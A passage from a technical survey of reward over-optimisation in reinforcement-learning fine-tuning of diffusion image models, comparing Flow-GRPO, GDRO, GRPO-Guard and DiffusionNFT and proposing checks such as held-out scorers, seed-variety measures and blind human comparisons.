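| PickScore | 54% | 68% | 23.50 | 0.280 | 0.316 |

Training on PickScore lowered the model's GenEval accuracy from 63% to 54%. This fits the earlier result that training Qwen-Image on HPS v2 also lowered its GenEval accuracy. But the PickScore-trained model improved on PickScore, HPS v2.1, ImageReward, UnifiedReward and the aesthetic score, so a paper that reported only those five scores would not show the loss. The models trained on GenEval and text had no comparable loss.

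Scores can also rank two methods in the wrong order. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a FLUX model trained with DanceGRPO scored 0.361 on HPS v2.1, while a version with a correction for the reward's bias scored 0.319. But the corrected version scored 4.7% higher on aesthetics and 6.1% higher on CLIP, and its pictures were more varied.

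### Policy gradients against offline training

Wang, Chen and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with their own offline method, GDRO, which learns from 16 stored pictures per prompt and their rewards. Both trained FLUX.1-dev to render text. People then picked the best picture for text accuracy, match to the prompt and quality:

| Model | Accuracy by text reader | Best text | Best match | Best quality |
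|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | – | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 87% | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO | 87% | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, higher accuracy | 95% | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie between the trained models | – | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

Raising Flow-GRPO's accuracy from 87% to 95% halved its share of wins for image quality, while people comparing the text usually called a tie. UnifiedReward's style score only slightly reflected the decline in quality, at 3.05 compared with 3.26 for the original model.

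At equal text accuracy, GDRO won on quality about twice as often as Flow-GRPO. This is a good result for offline training, though the advantage may not come from using stored images. GDRO also applies the ordinary denoising loss to the best image in each group, because without it even that image became less likely, as happens in Diffusion-DPO.

### GRPO-Guard: why clipping doesn't stop over-optimisation

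Flow-GRPO clips the importance ratio to keep any one update from going too far. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that this limit hardly ever applies to updates from good pictures. For one value in a noisy image, let $d$ be the distance that training has moved the mean, in units of the sampler's noise, and let $z$ be the noise drawn. Then

$$\log\rho = d\,z-\frac{d^2}{2}$$

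The term with $z$ nearly averages out over the many thousands of values in an image, while $d^2/2$ always lowers the ratio. If $d=0.02$ everywhere, the average ratio is about 0.9998. Their Flow-GRPO runs clip at 0.9999 and 1.0001, so training keeps reinforcing a step from a good picture, whose ratio stays below the upper limit, but stops updating on a step from a bad picture, whose ratio falls below the lower one. In their measurements, no ratio exceeded the upper limit at any step, and nearly all the clipping at the lower limit happened at the last, least noisy step.

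GRPO-Guard removes the $d^2/2$ term and rescales the ratios so that one limit works at every step. It also evens out the gradients, which in Flow-GRPO differ about twentyfold between steps and are largest when little noise remains. (That may be one reason why Qwen-Image-2.0's developers could slow reward hacking by training mostly on high-noise steps.)

Wang, Liang and colleagues measured the damage by averaging HPS v2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores relative to the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. After training on rendered text, the average was 12% lower with Flow-GRPO and 1% lower with GRPO-Guard, although the two methods had almost the same text accuracy. After training on GenEval, it was 16% lower with Flow-GRPO and 11% lower with GRPO-Guard. With PickScore as the reward, the average rose under both methods, even though Flow-GRPO produced nearly identical faces across seeds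 and bodies that were out of proportion.

All these runs left out the KL penalty that Flow-GRPO's developers recommend, so they don't show that GRPO-Guard is better than Flow-GRPO with the penalty. The penalty may protect image quality better than GRPO-Guard does. In the GenEval runs, ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.03 with the penalty and fell from 1.06 to 0.87 with GRPO-Guard, although the test prompts differed. GRPO-Guard's advantage is that it avoids the slower training that comes with the penalty. Neither method can correct a reward model that overrates bad pictures.

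### The complaint about DiffusionNFT's pictures

DiffusionNFT scores very well, but Fang and colleagues criticised its pictures in the Flow-OPD paper of May 2026. In their example, the model drew the requested text and sunset correctly but added malformed hands and stray oranges, and made surfaces look smooth and plastic. A Qwen model rating pictures from 1 to 5 gave DiffusionNFT 3.74 and Flow-OPD 4.05.

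Flow-OPD is a rival method, and a few chosen pictures can't show how common the faults are. The scores also support the complaint only weakly, because the judge's instructions put following the prompt ahead of appearance in the overall score. The original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium got 3.45 on the same scale, so DiffusionNFT still scored higher than the model it started from. The complaint is plausible, because common scorers detect artefacts poorly, but a blind comparison by people would be a much better test.

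### Which failure to expect

| Choice of method | Failure to look for | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A rule as the reward | Bare scenes, oversized lettering, artefacts | Ordinary prompts, judged for quality |
| A preference model as the reward | One style, similar faces, worse counting | Several seeds per prompt; GenEval |
| Reward gradients | Near-identical pictures, often early in training | Samples saved at short intervals |
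| DPO on stored pairs | Oversaturated colours; preferred pictures become less likely | Denoising error on winners kept out of training |
| A prompt rewriter | Styles and settings nobody requested | The rewritten prompt |

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the usual pattern with reward gradients, in which HPS v2.1 goes up while other rewards and visible quality go down. Plotting a second score during training can show when to stop.

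### A checking procedure

Four checks detect most of these failures. Each compares the trained model with the original on the same prompts, using the sampler settings users will have.

Evaluation should include a **held-out scorer**, one that played no part in training or in selecting the training data. *CRAFT* (2026) leaves PickScore out of its evaluation because most of the methods it compares had trained on Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore. A held-out scorer catches overfitting to one reward's quirks, but it misses faults that scorers share, such as poor detection of artefacts. A scorer closely related to the training reward is hardly independent of it.

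A win rate computed with the training reward shows only that training raised that reward, not by how much. Suppose training adds a faint warm tint that raises every picture's PickScore by 0.05 and changes nothing else. The tuned model then wins 100% of comparisons by PickScore, though people may see no difference. The same caution applies to Diff.-NPO's win rates, because the five scorers used to compute them had also ranked its training pairs.

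**Measure variety across seeds.** *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* (2026) generates 32 pictures for each of 32 prompts. A network such as CLIP or DreamSim turns each picture into a list of numbers $f_i$, and the average distance between the $n$ pictures for one prompt is

$$V=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(f_i,f_j)\big)$$

With 32 pictures, that is an average over 496 pairs. A sharp fall in $V$ reveals the collapse that single-picture scores missed in Flow-GRPO. But $V$ doesn't measure quality, and artefacts can raise it. A small fall can even result from an improvement. If half the pictures used to show the wrong number of giraffes, correcting them makes the pictures more alike. Guidance also reduces variety, so both models need the same guidance strength.

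**Blind comparisons with people can catch flaws that scorers miss**, such as plastic skin and extra fingers. Raters see two pictures in random order, without knowing which model made each, and judge the match to the prompt and the quality separately. With 100 pairs, the number in GRPO-Guard's study, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a 55% win rate could be chance. With 400 pairs, it is about 5 points. A rater who sees only one picture from each model can't notice that all the other seeds give the same face, so a few trials should show a grid of pictures from each model.

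Evaluation should include prompts from outside the training set. New prompts from the same template test whether the model has memorised particular requests. Prompts of another kind, such as DrawBench after training on GenEval, test whether it has lost other skills. These tests also need a suitable judge, because a model that learned to draw bare, ugly scenes for GenEval's object detector could pass the same detector's checks on new objects.
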